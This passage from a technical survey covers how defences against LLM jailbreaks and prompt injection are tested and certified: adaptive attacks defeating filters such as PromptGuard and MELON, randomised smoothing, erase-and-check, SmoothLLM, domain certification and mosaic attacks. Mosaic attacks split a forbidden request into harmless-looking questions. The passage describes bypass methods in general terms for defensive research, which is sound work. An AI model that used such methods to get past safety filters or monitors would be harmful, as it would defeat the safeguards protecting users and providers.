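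In the last family of defences, Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of the model. The rule about secrets allows the defender to keep the key secret, since the defender can change it at will. But Nasr and colleagues didn't need the key to find texts that passed the check and still switched the model to the attacker's task.

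MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the untrusted text must have caused them. The defence works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run, so it relies partly on keeping its design secret. In one test, a search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with access to MELON's paper and code.

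### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Running the search several times would probably have narrowed the gap, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

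The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, but they could watch the agent's actions after each attempt and revise their text. An attacker can therefore adapt to a defence by learning from feedback, without knowing its design. By contrast, *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and publishes the first layer's detectors and thresholds in full. An attacker who has read them can get past that layer without trial and error.

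### What a fixed list measures

Let s_D(a) be the success rate of attack a against defence D, let L be a fixed list of attacks, and let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. A test on the list usually reports the average on the left, whereas robustness depends on the maximum on the right:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a\in L} s_D(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} s_D(a)$$

The average over a fixed list of attacks can be zero while the maximum over all allowed attacks is 100%. The average is also easy to lower, because the list existed before the defence did, so a developer can train on it or build a filter that recognises the wording of its entries. An adaptive attacker chooses the attack a after seeing the defence D, which is what the title *The Attacker Moves Second* refers to.

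One set of results from Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading tests with a fixed attack can be. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted AgentDojo's standard fixed attack every time, so any defence added to it would also have shown a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the bare model, 75% with PromptGuard added and 81% with Protect AI's detector. Neither filter measurably protected this model against the search, and the fixed test couldn't have revealed that.

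A fixed list of attack prompts can still expose a bad defence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits jailbreak defences with prompts that are already public, on the reasoning that strength against cleverer attacks can't excuse a defence that fails against these. Carlini and colleagues likewise call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum. Failing such a test is strong evidence that a defence isn't robust, even though passing would be only weak evidence of robustness.

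### Why text has no standard attack

Image researchers can run AutoAttack to get a fairly good estimate of robustness. They can also check whether an attack is working by removing the limit on how much it can change the image. Its success rate should then reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the whole image. Athalye and colleagues point out that a lower rate means the attack is at fault.

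Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't carry over to language. The attacker is already allowed to write anything, yet automated attacks often fail, even against models with no special defence. A low success rate may therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and testers have no quick way to tell which.

Gradients help little with discrete text, and the attacker also has no formula that directly measures success. An attack on an image classifier can raise the loss on the true label, but a program that searches for jailbreaks has to raise a proxy, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help, or a grade from another model. Nasr and colleagues saw their reinforcement-learning attacker raise its score without succeeding, so they checked the reported attacks by hand.

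The amount of computation an attack needs also matters. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, optimises 20 added tokens over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps per image in training.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents have weakened that conclusion. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an agent broke 18 of 24 image defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code, which was harder for it to work with. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had designed attack programs that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and argued that defences should, at a minimum, withstand this kind of automated research.

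### Closed models that change

A researcher who doubts the result of an image attack can usually download the same network and repeat the attack. Many of the most important language models are available only through their developers' servers. Rando and colleagues point out that developers update these models without notice, so a later researcher may be testing a different model under the same name, or the same model behind a new filter.

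Schwinn and colleagues give the example of attacks that researchers optimised on open models in 2023 and that also worked on the largest commercial ones. Developers soon updated some of those commercial models, and the attacks stopped working on them. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the updates had made the models more robust or had only blocked those particular attacks. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, only greater robustness would count as progress.

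Researchers often don't record exactly what they tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that more than a fifth didn't identify the exact model used. This matters because they also found that measured resistance to jailbreaks changed with the model's dated version and with quantisation, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory. The 72 papers include work that uses language models to find software bugs, so the proportion may be different among papers on attacks alone.

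Schwinn and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period. They also recommend doing more of the work on open models, since making even a small one robust is still an unsolved problem.

### The defenders' replies

Developers can answer that they have to protect users, and that layers of partly secret safeguards help them do so. Many attackers copy prompts from the internet and give up when these fail. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some attacks of this kind and are worth having as one layer among several. An up-to-date list of circulating prompts may even be a better test of a defence against such attackers than an adaptive attack, because it resembles what they will send.

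Layered filters look stronger when tested on a fixed list of attacks than they are against an attacker who adapts. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of the list, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 0.1%. But an adaptive attacker can search beyond the list, and needs only one text that all three miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

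Filters for language models have an advantage that detectors for adversarial images lacked. An image detector had to detect a faint pattern of noise, and the model's output gave it little information because it was only a label. Schwinn and colleagues note that a language filter can examine both the request and the answer, and that such filters have done well in tests. This is a good reason to expect more from them than from the ten image detectors of 2017, but they should still be tested against attacks adapted to them, as those detectors were.

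Secrecy slows attackers down, but it also keeps out independent researchers, and Rando and colleagues warn that this has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. A developer can largely answer this objection by giving the details to hired testers but not to the public. Nasr and colleagues ask companies to do this, giving human red teamers a full description of the defences.

Defenders also say that newer models are harder to attack, and results from 2025 partly support this. Without any added defence, the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, after a median of 13 queries. It succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, and those successes took a median of 58 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

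### Testing practice in 2026

Adaptive testing has become more common since *The Attacker Moves Second*, but it isn't yet the norm. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), most defences against prompt injection are still evaluated by a single attack success rate against fixed, handwritten texts. In the paper's benchmark, a language model rewrites the injected text, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of them, and its success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%. It did no better against the fifth, a runtime monitor that runs outside the model and allows or denies each tool call by fixed rules.

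Ma and colleagues object that people helped to create many of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, which makes them hard to reproduce or run at scale. Their own attacker is repeatable and takes few resources to run, but it has no information about which defence it faces, so a defence that survives it hasn't met the 2019 standard. It may also be weaker than the earlier attacks, which got past PIGuard 49% to 71% of the time, although on different models.

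*PIArena* (2026), another platform for testing prompt injection, also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones against nearly all defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports a similar gap. But it tested fixed attacks on 420 cases and adaptive ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

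Some developers now try to break their own new defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims and applies it to the defence it proposes. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) also varies what the attacker knows, from an outsider to an insider with full information, though with only 30 scenarios and a budget of 10. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes evaluations as fragmented and often lacking standard benchmarks and reproducible protocols.

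Even an adaptive test can be too narrow, because the attacker may try a hundred variations on one technique and never try a different one that would have worked. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends that papers report, alongside the adaptive success rate, how much of the range of known techniques their attacks covered, with separate results for each class of technique. Such a breakdown might have exposed the weak tests of 2020, when nearly every image defence had an adaptive evaluation but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they tried.

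## Certified radii for text

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input can alter the model's decision, however the attacker finds the change. A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove this, because a different attack might succeed. Researchers already had a distance to use in proofs for images, but for text they had to choose what to count, such as swapped words, added tokens or edits. Some of the resulting proofs hold for every attack within the limit and others hold only if attacks behave in a particular way, but researchers call both kinds certificates.

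### Voting over noisy copies

The main method for images is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first exact guarantee for it. The method works with any classifier f:

1. Make many copies of the picture x and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
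2. Run f on every noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

These steps define a new classifier g, and the guarantee applies to g, not to f. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, with p above one half. Then g gives the same label to every picture within Euclidean distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed value stays below with probability p. With noise of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

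The proof works because moving the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance t, the winning label loses the most votes when all of f's errors lie in the direction of the move. In that worst case, its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value stays below z standard deviations above its mean. The label keeps its majority until t = 1.16, where its share reaches 50%. The proof doesn't depend on how f works or how the attacker chose the move.

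Within a Euclidean radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows changes up to a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover all of them.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to estimate a lower bound on it with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius this method can certify is about 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures and at a radius of 3 for 12%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

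A language model takes far longer to answer than an image classifier takes to label an image. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls smoothing the most scalable certification method, but says it needs too many samples to be practical for large models that combine images and text. The paper therefore studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples.

### Boxes around words

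Adding a little noise to a word does not produce another word, so the first certificates for text instead used interval bounds, a method researchers had developed for image networks. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word in a text with one from a short list of similar words. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to test one by one.

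The method instead draws a box around each word, which means it keeps a range for each number in the word's embedding. Suppose the attacker may choose "good", "great" or "fine", and the first number in the embedding is 0.2 for "good", 0.5 for "great" and 0.3 for "fine". The program records only that the number lies between 0.2 and 0.5. If the next layer multiplies it by −2, the result lies between −1.0 and −0.4. The program carries such ranges through every layer to the output. If even the worst value in the final range gives the right label, so does every permitted combination of words.

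A box also contains points that correspond to no word, so the ranges are wider than necessary and a proof can fail even for a robust text. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training networks to keep the final range narrow. On film reviews, the resulting models were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% after ordinary training.

The word lists were based on those in the 2018 genetic attack, whose substitutions often changed the meaning of the text. A certificate over such lists may therefore guarantee the original label for some texts whose correct label has changed.

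Interval bounds are now mostly of historical interest, because the ranges grow exponentially with a model's depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried them on BERT, a deep language model from 2018, and got no usable certificate, but certified 76.45% of film reviews with a method based on smoothing. Smoothing treats the model as a black box, so depth doesn't matter, and most later certificates for text use some form of it.

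### Hiding most of the text

For text, hiding words takes the place of adding noise. The proof comes from image research. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hid most of the pixels in each copy of a picture and took a vote among the classifier's predictions.

Suppose that a text has n tokens, each copy shows a random k of them, and the attacker has replaced r tokens. The probability that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

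$$u = \binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Such a copy is identical to one made from the original text, so the classifier must treat it the same way. In the worst case, every other copy switches from the winning label to a wrong one. The winning label's share p can therefore fall by at most 1 − u, and it keeps its majority if

$$p > \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-u) = 1.5 - u$$

For a text of 200 tokens of which each copy shows 20, the numbers are:

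| Replaced tokens | Chance that a copy shows none of them | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.587 | 0.913 |
| 6 | 0.527 | 0.973 |
| 7 | 0.473 | Impossible (1.027) |

No classifier can be certified against seven replacements in this setting, because more than half of the copies would show at least one replaced token. Showing only 10 tokens per copy raises the limit to 13 replacements. To reach that limit, the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.7% of copies while seeing only 5% of the text in each.

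Topic classifiers can remain accurate when most of the words are hidden. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results for an earlier masking method, RanMASK, on AG News, a set of short news items sorted by subject. With 90% of the words hidden, the classifier was 91.1% accurate, and the median certified radius was five words. This radius is partly an estimate, because the calculation assumes that masked copies showing a replaced word had been labelled correctly before the replacement about as often as masked copies in general. An attacker may choose words for which that isn't true. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search engines, where the attacker alters a document to change its rank.

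### Masking with noise-trained models

A harmful request is much harder to recognise from a tenth of its words than a sports report is. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on prompts with random parts hidden, so that the model learns to infer intent from fragments. At run time, the model receives copies of the prompt, each containing the developer's instructions in full and a random share of the user's tokens. A vote over the model's decisions on these copies determines whether it refuses.

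They report a median certified radius of 8 tokens when each copy shows 70% of the user's text, and 28 when it shows 10%. These radii are wrong because the algorithm that produced them uses the paper's main theorem, which contains an error. In the notation above, the theorem requires a vote share of only 1 − u, while the proof beneath it gives 1.5 − u, the same condition that Levine and Feizi derived. A later formula in the paper also agrees with the proof.

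A simple case shows that the theorem can't be right. Suppose each copy shows 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one token in the prompt. The replacement then appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complies whenever that token appears, the vote flips, even if every copy of the original prompt led to a refusal. So if copies show half of the text or more, no vote can certify even one replacement without assumptions about the model.

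The table compares the published radii with the largest radii the proof allows in the best case, a unanimous vote. MMLU is a 57-subject multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
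| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend the 70% setting, for which the proof certifies nothing. The settings with a real certificate make the model much worse at answering questions. A developer might avoid that loss in quality by using the masked copies only to decide whether to refuse, and then answering from the full prompt.

The proof also assumes that the original and altered texts have the same length, so it covers replaced tokens but not the added tokens that the best-known automated attacks on language models use. The test results don't depend on the theorem. In the 70% setting, the success rate of the gradient attack GCG fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Like the evidence for other defences, this result applies only to the attacks tested.

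### Deleting tokens instead of hiding them

Researchers certify against added tokens by deleting tokens at random. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this method for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes. The method deletes each token in each copy of the input with a fixed probability and keeps the remaining tokens in order. The classifier labels the shortened copies, and a majority vote decides the final label. The resulting certificate covers edit distance, so the attacker may insert, delete and replace tokens.

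Random deletion limits the effect of insertions because it can remove every inserted token. If each token is deleted with probability 0.9, all r inserted tokens disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^r, and what remains looks exactly like a randomly shortened copy of the original. A label that had a share p of the votes for the original text therefore keeps a share of at least 0.9^r × p. If p = 0.99, the share is at least 52.6% after six insertions, but the guarantee drops below half at seven.

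A deletion rate that suits a long document may leave almost nothing of a short sentence, so *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate to the input. All three methods certify classifiers, so a developer could use them on a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, but not directly on a chatbot's free-text answers.

### Checking every shortened prompt

A filter for harmful prompts has an advantage over a topic classifier because only one of its two errors, letting a harmful prompt through, helps a jailbreaker. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) used this asymmetry in a procedure called erase-and-check.

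Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of up to d tokens to a harmful request P. The defender runs a safety filter on the whole input, then on the input with its last token removed, its last two removed, and so on up to d. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 versions, the defender rejects the input. One of the versions must be P itself, so if the filter flags P, the defender will also reject P with any suffix of up to d tokens.

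The defender can therefore measure the guarantee without running an attack. Erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of harmful requests with any such suffix attached as the filter catches with no suffix. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model, they trained on 400 of the requests and certified all of the remaining 120. Without erase-and-check, the filter missed every harmful request when they attacked it with 20-token suffixes.

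Each extra check gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. At d = 20, erase-and-check still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. These prompts averaged about 14 tokens, so the test shows little about long documents.

Erase-and-check needs only one shortened version of a prompt to be flagged. A majority vote would give a weaker result because it would need most versions to be flagged, and shortened versions of a harmful request soon stop being harmful. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same versions can't certify suffixes longer than d/2.

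The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an input of 26 tokens of which up to six are the attacker's, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 142 |
| Anywhere, scattered | 313,912 |

With DistilBERT, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for two. Faster variants check only some versions of each prompt. One caught more than 90% of GCG's attacks on the filter after checking 30% of the versions, but it provides no certificate.

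The one-sided guarantee of erase-and-check suits jailbreaks better than prompt injection. In prompt injection, a third party who writes part of the input may try to make the assistant refuse the user's legitimate requests, and erase-and-check gives no guarantee against that.

### A certificate that depends on the attack

SmoothLLM protects the chatbot itself, without a separate prompt filter. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing about a tenth of the characters in a suffix found by GCG usually makes the suffix fail. The defence therefore makes N copies of the prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge marks each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

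Randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt and taking a vote across the responses reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1% in tests with more than six copies. It reduced the success rate of PAIR's fluent rewrites by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4. The random changes also made the models less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak avoided the loss on an instruction-following test.

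The certificate needs an assumption. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. For such a suffix, one can calculate the probability α that a randomly altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak. The defence then succeeds with probability

$$\Pr\big[X \ge N/2\big], \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N,\alpha)$$

where X is the number of copies that don't produce a jailbreak. It behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α.

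SmoothLLM's mathematics is sound, but its guarantee holds only if changing enough characters in the adversarial suffix makes the attack fail. The attacker chooses the suffix, and nothing in the proof rules out one that survives these changes. Erase-and-check's guarantee depends only on how the defender's own filter treats the plain request, which the defender can check in advance. Masking and deletion depend on votes that the defender can count, so their guarantees hold for any attack within their limits, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

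Robey and colleagues looked for stronger suffixes. Gradients can't pass through SmoothLLM's random character changes, so they ran GCG against a stand-in that smooths over tokens instead, then tested the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These worked no better than ordinary suffixes, which supports the assumption only for this adaptation of GCG.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) later replaced the random characters with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, partly to keep the model useful. It supports its claims with tests on three models and three attacks.

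### Replacing "never" with "rarely"

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption behind SmoothLLM's certificate and found that it fails. They ran GCG and PAIR on two models with 7 billion parameters and changed more and more characters in the attack text. The success rate fell quickly at first, then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the fitted curve is

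$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013$$

so about 1.3% of attacks survive any number of changes. Some of these may be judging errors, since Robey and colleagues found that some judges count a model's complaint about garbled input as a jailbreak. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that works through meaning.

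Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume less. In their version, once k or more characters of a suffix have changed, a copy still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. Their worked case goes as follows:

1. An organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time against attacks like GCG, and sets ε = 0.05.
2. According to the fitted curve, the success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so k = 6.
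3. The prompt has 240 characters, including a suffix of 100. Each copy changes 24 characters at random, and the chance that at least six fall in the suffix is 97.8%.
4. A copy therefore fails to produce a jailbreak with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929.
5. With ten copies, the formula gives a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000, far better than the organisation asked for.

The weak point is the value of ε, which is defined for a single suffix, whereas the curve averages over attacks on many different requests. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case voting works as calculated. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty nearly always survives and the rest never do. Voting doesn't help then, because the defence fails on one attack in twenty however many copies it uses, and an attacker who finds a suffix that survives can keep using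 it. Treating cases of unequal difficulty as equal also distorted the predictions for repeated prompt injection, but there it made the defences look worse than they were.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume a non-adaptive attacker, who can't adjust the suffix to the altered copies, so the curve doesn't cover attacks designed to defeat SmoothLLM. They acknowledge that the fitted numbers apply to only one combination of model and attack, and that users would have to measure them again for their own case. The curve is useful for forecasting how SmoothLLM will do against known attacks, but it can't support claims about untried attacks, which a certificate is meant to cover.

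### What lies outside the radius

Even an unconditional certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one prompt. For example, a proof might show that a model will still refuse a request after any six of its tokens are replaced. A paraphrase that changes nearly every word lies outside that radius, as does a different harmful request, which needs its own certificate. Jailbreakers don't have to stay close to the certified wording, so the share of a benchmark's requests that a defence certifies is weak evidence about requests that aren't in the benchmark.

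The neighbourhood can also be too large. "How do I forge a passport?" and "How do I renew a passport?" differ by one word, so a filter that provably refuses everything within one replacement of the first question also refuses the second. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens, so six replacements can change more than a third of a typical request, and many of the resulting texts are harmless. A large certified radius around a short request would therefore be a sign that the filter refuses too much. Image research avoided most of this problem because changing pixel values by up to 8 levels out of 255 rarely alters what a picture shows.

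Erase-and-check mostly avoids it too, because the attacker may only add text, so the harmful request remains in the input. But the filter rejects any input that begins with a request it would flag, as long as the text after it is short enough. This includes a question from a content moderator who quotes such a request and then asks why it breaks the rules. Kumar and colleagues left attacks that change the harmful request itself for future work.

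They defend the narrow threat model by arguing that suffix attacks are a real class and worth excluding. GCG can generate suffixes automatically in unlimited numbers, and a single suffix can work on several requests and several models. Suffixes of only 20 tokens had succeeded up to 84% of the time against commercial models whose parameters the attackers couldn't see. Filters that look for gibberish stop many of these attacks but would miss suffixes that read naturally, while the proof covers both kinds.

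This argument is good within limits, and it resembles the one Carlini and colleagues made in 2019 that small-norm robustness is a necessary first step. In the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, the two most successful of five automated attacks both searched for tokens to add. A defender who could permanently exclude such additions would force attackers to use weaker automated attacks or write their own by hand. But the exclusion holds only for additions of the certified length and position, and the contest held by Nasr and colleagues showed that writing attacks by hand is not a great obstacle.

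## Guarantees about outputs that hold for every prompt

A certificate for one prompt covers only texts close to it, so a jailbreaker can write a prompt it doesn't cover. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the output that hold for any prompt. They have done this for chatbots with a narrow task. For general assistants, most formal results are negative, and each depends on an assumption that real systems only partly meet.

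### A cap from a model that never reads the prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a chatbot built for one subject, such as health advice, and an attacker who wants its help with something else, such as tax fraud. Their guarantee, called domain certification, is an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot gives any particular off-topic answer. The limit holds for every possible prompt.

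Their method, VALID, uses two models. The main model L is a capable language model that reads the prompt x and writes an answer y. The guide model G is a small model trained only on text about the permitted subject. It never receives the prompt and only assigns a probability to the answer. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

1. L writes an answer y of N tokens.
2. The system compares the probability of y under L, given the prompt, with its probability under G.
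3. If log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] is at most kN, the user receives the answer. The developer chooses the threshold k.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the chatbot declines to answer.

The probability that the user receives y then satisfies

$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The system releases y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so each attempt produces and releases y with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability of releasing y is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can raise it.

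Emde and colleagues illustrate the method with a main model that gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it isn't. With answers of ten tokens, one attempt and k = 2, the numbers are:

| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the main model | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Probability under the guide | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ |
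| Cap | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Result | Released | Rejected |

The attacker can get the off-topic answer released only with a prompt under which the main model almost never writes it. A prompt that makes the main model more likely to write the answer pushes it further above the cap.

Emde and colleagues ran a test on medical questions with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. Capping the probability of every off-topic answer in the test set at 1 in 100,000 meant refusing 15% of good medical answers. They also used PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, and counted a question as correct only if the system would also have released the right answer. The score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the 1 in 100,000 cap, and to 47.7% with a cap of 1 in 10 billion.

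### What a cap on single answers leaves open

The cap applies to each wording separately, but an attacker usually doesn't care which wording the model produces. Suppose that a prompt makes the main model choose evenly among 25 off-topic tokens at each of the ten positions. Each token then has a probability of 0.04, which is four times the 0.01 that the guide model gives it and just within the threshold. There are about 10¹⁴ such answers, each with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Each answer is within the cap, yet the attacker gets an off-topic answer every time. Real guide models give off-topic text far less probability than in this example, so the attack may be hard to carry out, but the certificate doesn't rule it out.

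Adding up the caps for all forbidden answers would limit the total probability of producing one. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can compute this sum, because forbidden answers are too numerous and can't be precisely described. Instead, they report the highest cap on any single answer in a finite test set. They suggest that if a developer can tolerate one off-topic answer from the test set per year, a chatbot that receives ten requests per second needs a cap of about one in a billion. But if a thousand answers in the set have probabilities close to the cap, the true rate could be a thousand times higher.

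The guide also has no access to the question, so a tax chatbot might release "Once a year" as an answer to how often to shower because it would be a good answer about tax returns. A small guide often can't distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite either, so VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject without making its advice safe. A general assistant has no narrow subject on which to train the guide.

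### Harmless questions whose answers add up

Limiting each answer doesn't stop an attacker who combines permitted answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such attacks mosaic prompts. Its examples are malicious programs whose parts all have ordinary uses, so a user can request each part in a separate conversation. Even if a filter permits only two outputs, the attacker can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions.

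The extreme version works only if the model follows such instructions without error and the provider doesn't inspect them, while the ordinary version requires an attacker who already knows how the parts fit together.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) builds a threat model around this kind of attack. A security adversary, such as a jailbreaker, wants the model to produce a forbidden output. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and may do so without receiving any forbidden output. A judge that grades one answer at a time can't detect this, so the paper measures the change in the attacker's beliefs.

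Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p_1 \,\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence gains 1.98, while one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% gains only 0.02. Confidence rises ninefold in both cases, but the second attacker still doesn't know the answer. The measure also leaves out what the attacker already knew, since the model didn't reveal it.

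Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent them to a larger model behind the same filter, and combined the answers. They compared this with PAIR, which rewrites the forbidden request itself. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, leakage on biology was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for PAIR. On chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. A splitting attack typically had six interactions, and the filter flagged about one interaction in every three attacks.

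Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, so these figures don't show how much practical help the attacker received.

### The cost of limiting leakage

As in image research, a defence in this threat model has a budget ε, but here the budget limits what the attacker learns. Glukhov and colleagues require that the expected leakage stay below ε for any k questions and any prior beliefs in a specified set. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term that is zero when the answers are suitably independent.

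One proposed mechanism meets the limit by returning the model's answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest expected leakage from a single answer. Suppose one answer could take an attacker from a 25% guess to certainty, a leakage of 1.39. If the provider wants to allow a tenth of this in total over 20 questions, each question may leak only 1/200 of 1.39, so the system has to return an empty reply 199 times out of 200.

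Honest users lose the same share of answers to any question the mechanism covers. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit on usefulness that applies to every mechanism meeting the leakage limit. A user can still learn a lot if the knowledge they want differs from the dangerous knowledge, but not if the two mostly overlap.

The mechanism is hard to deploy because the provider must know which questions are dangerous, what the right answers are and what attackers already believe. If the set of possible beliefs includes attackers with almost no confidence in the right answer, the system can hardly ever answer, because under this measure those attackers can gain an almost unlimited amount. The threat model is therefore more useful for testing than for designing a defence.

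### One attacker behind many accounts

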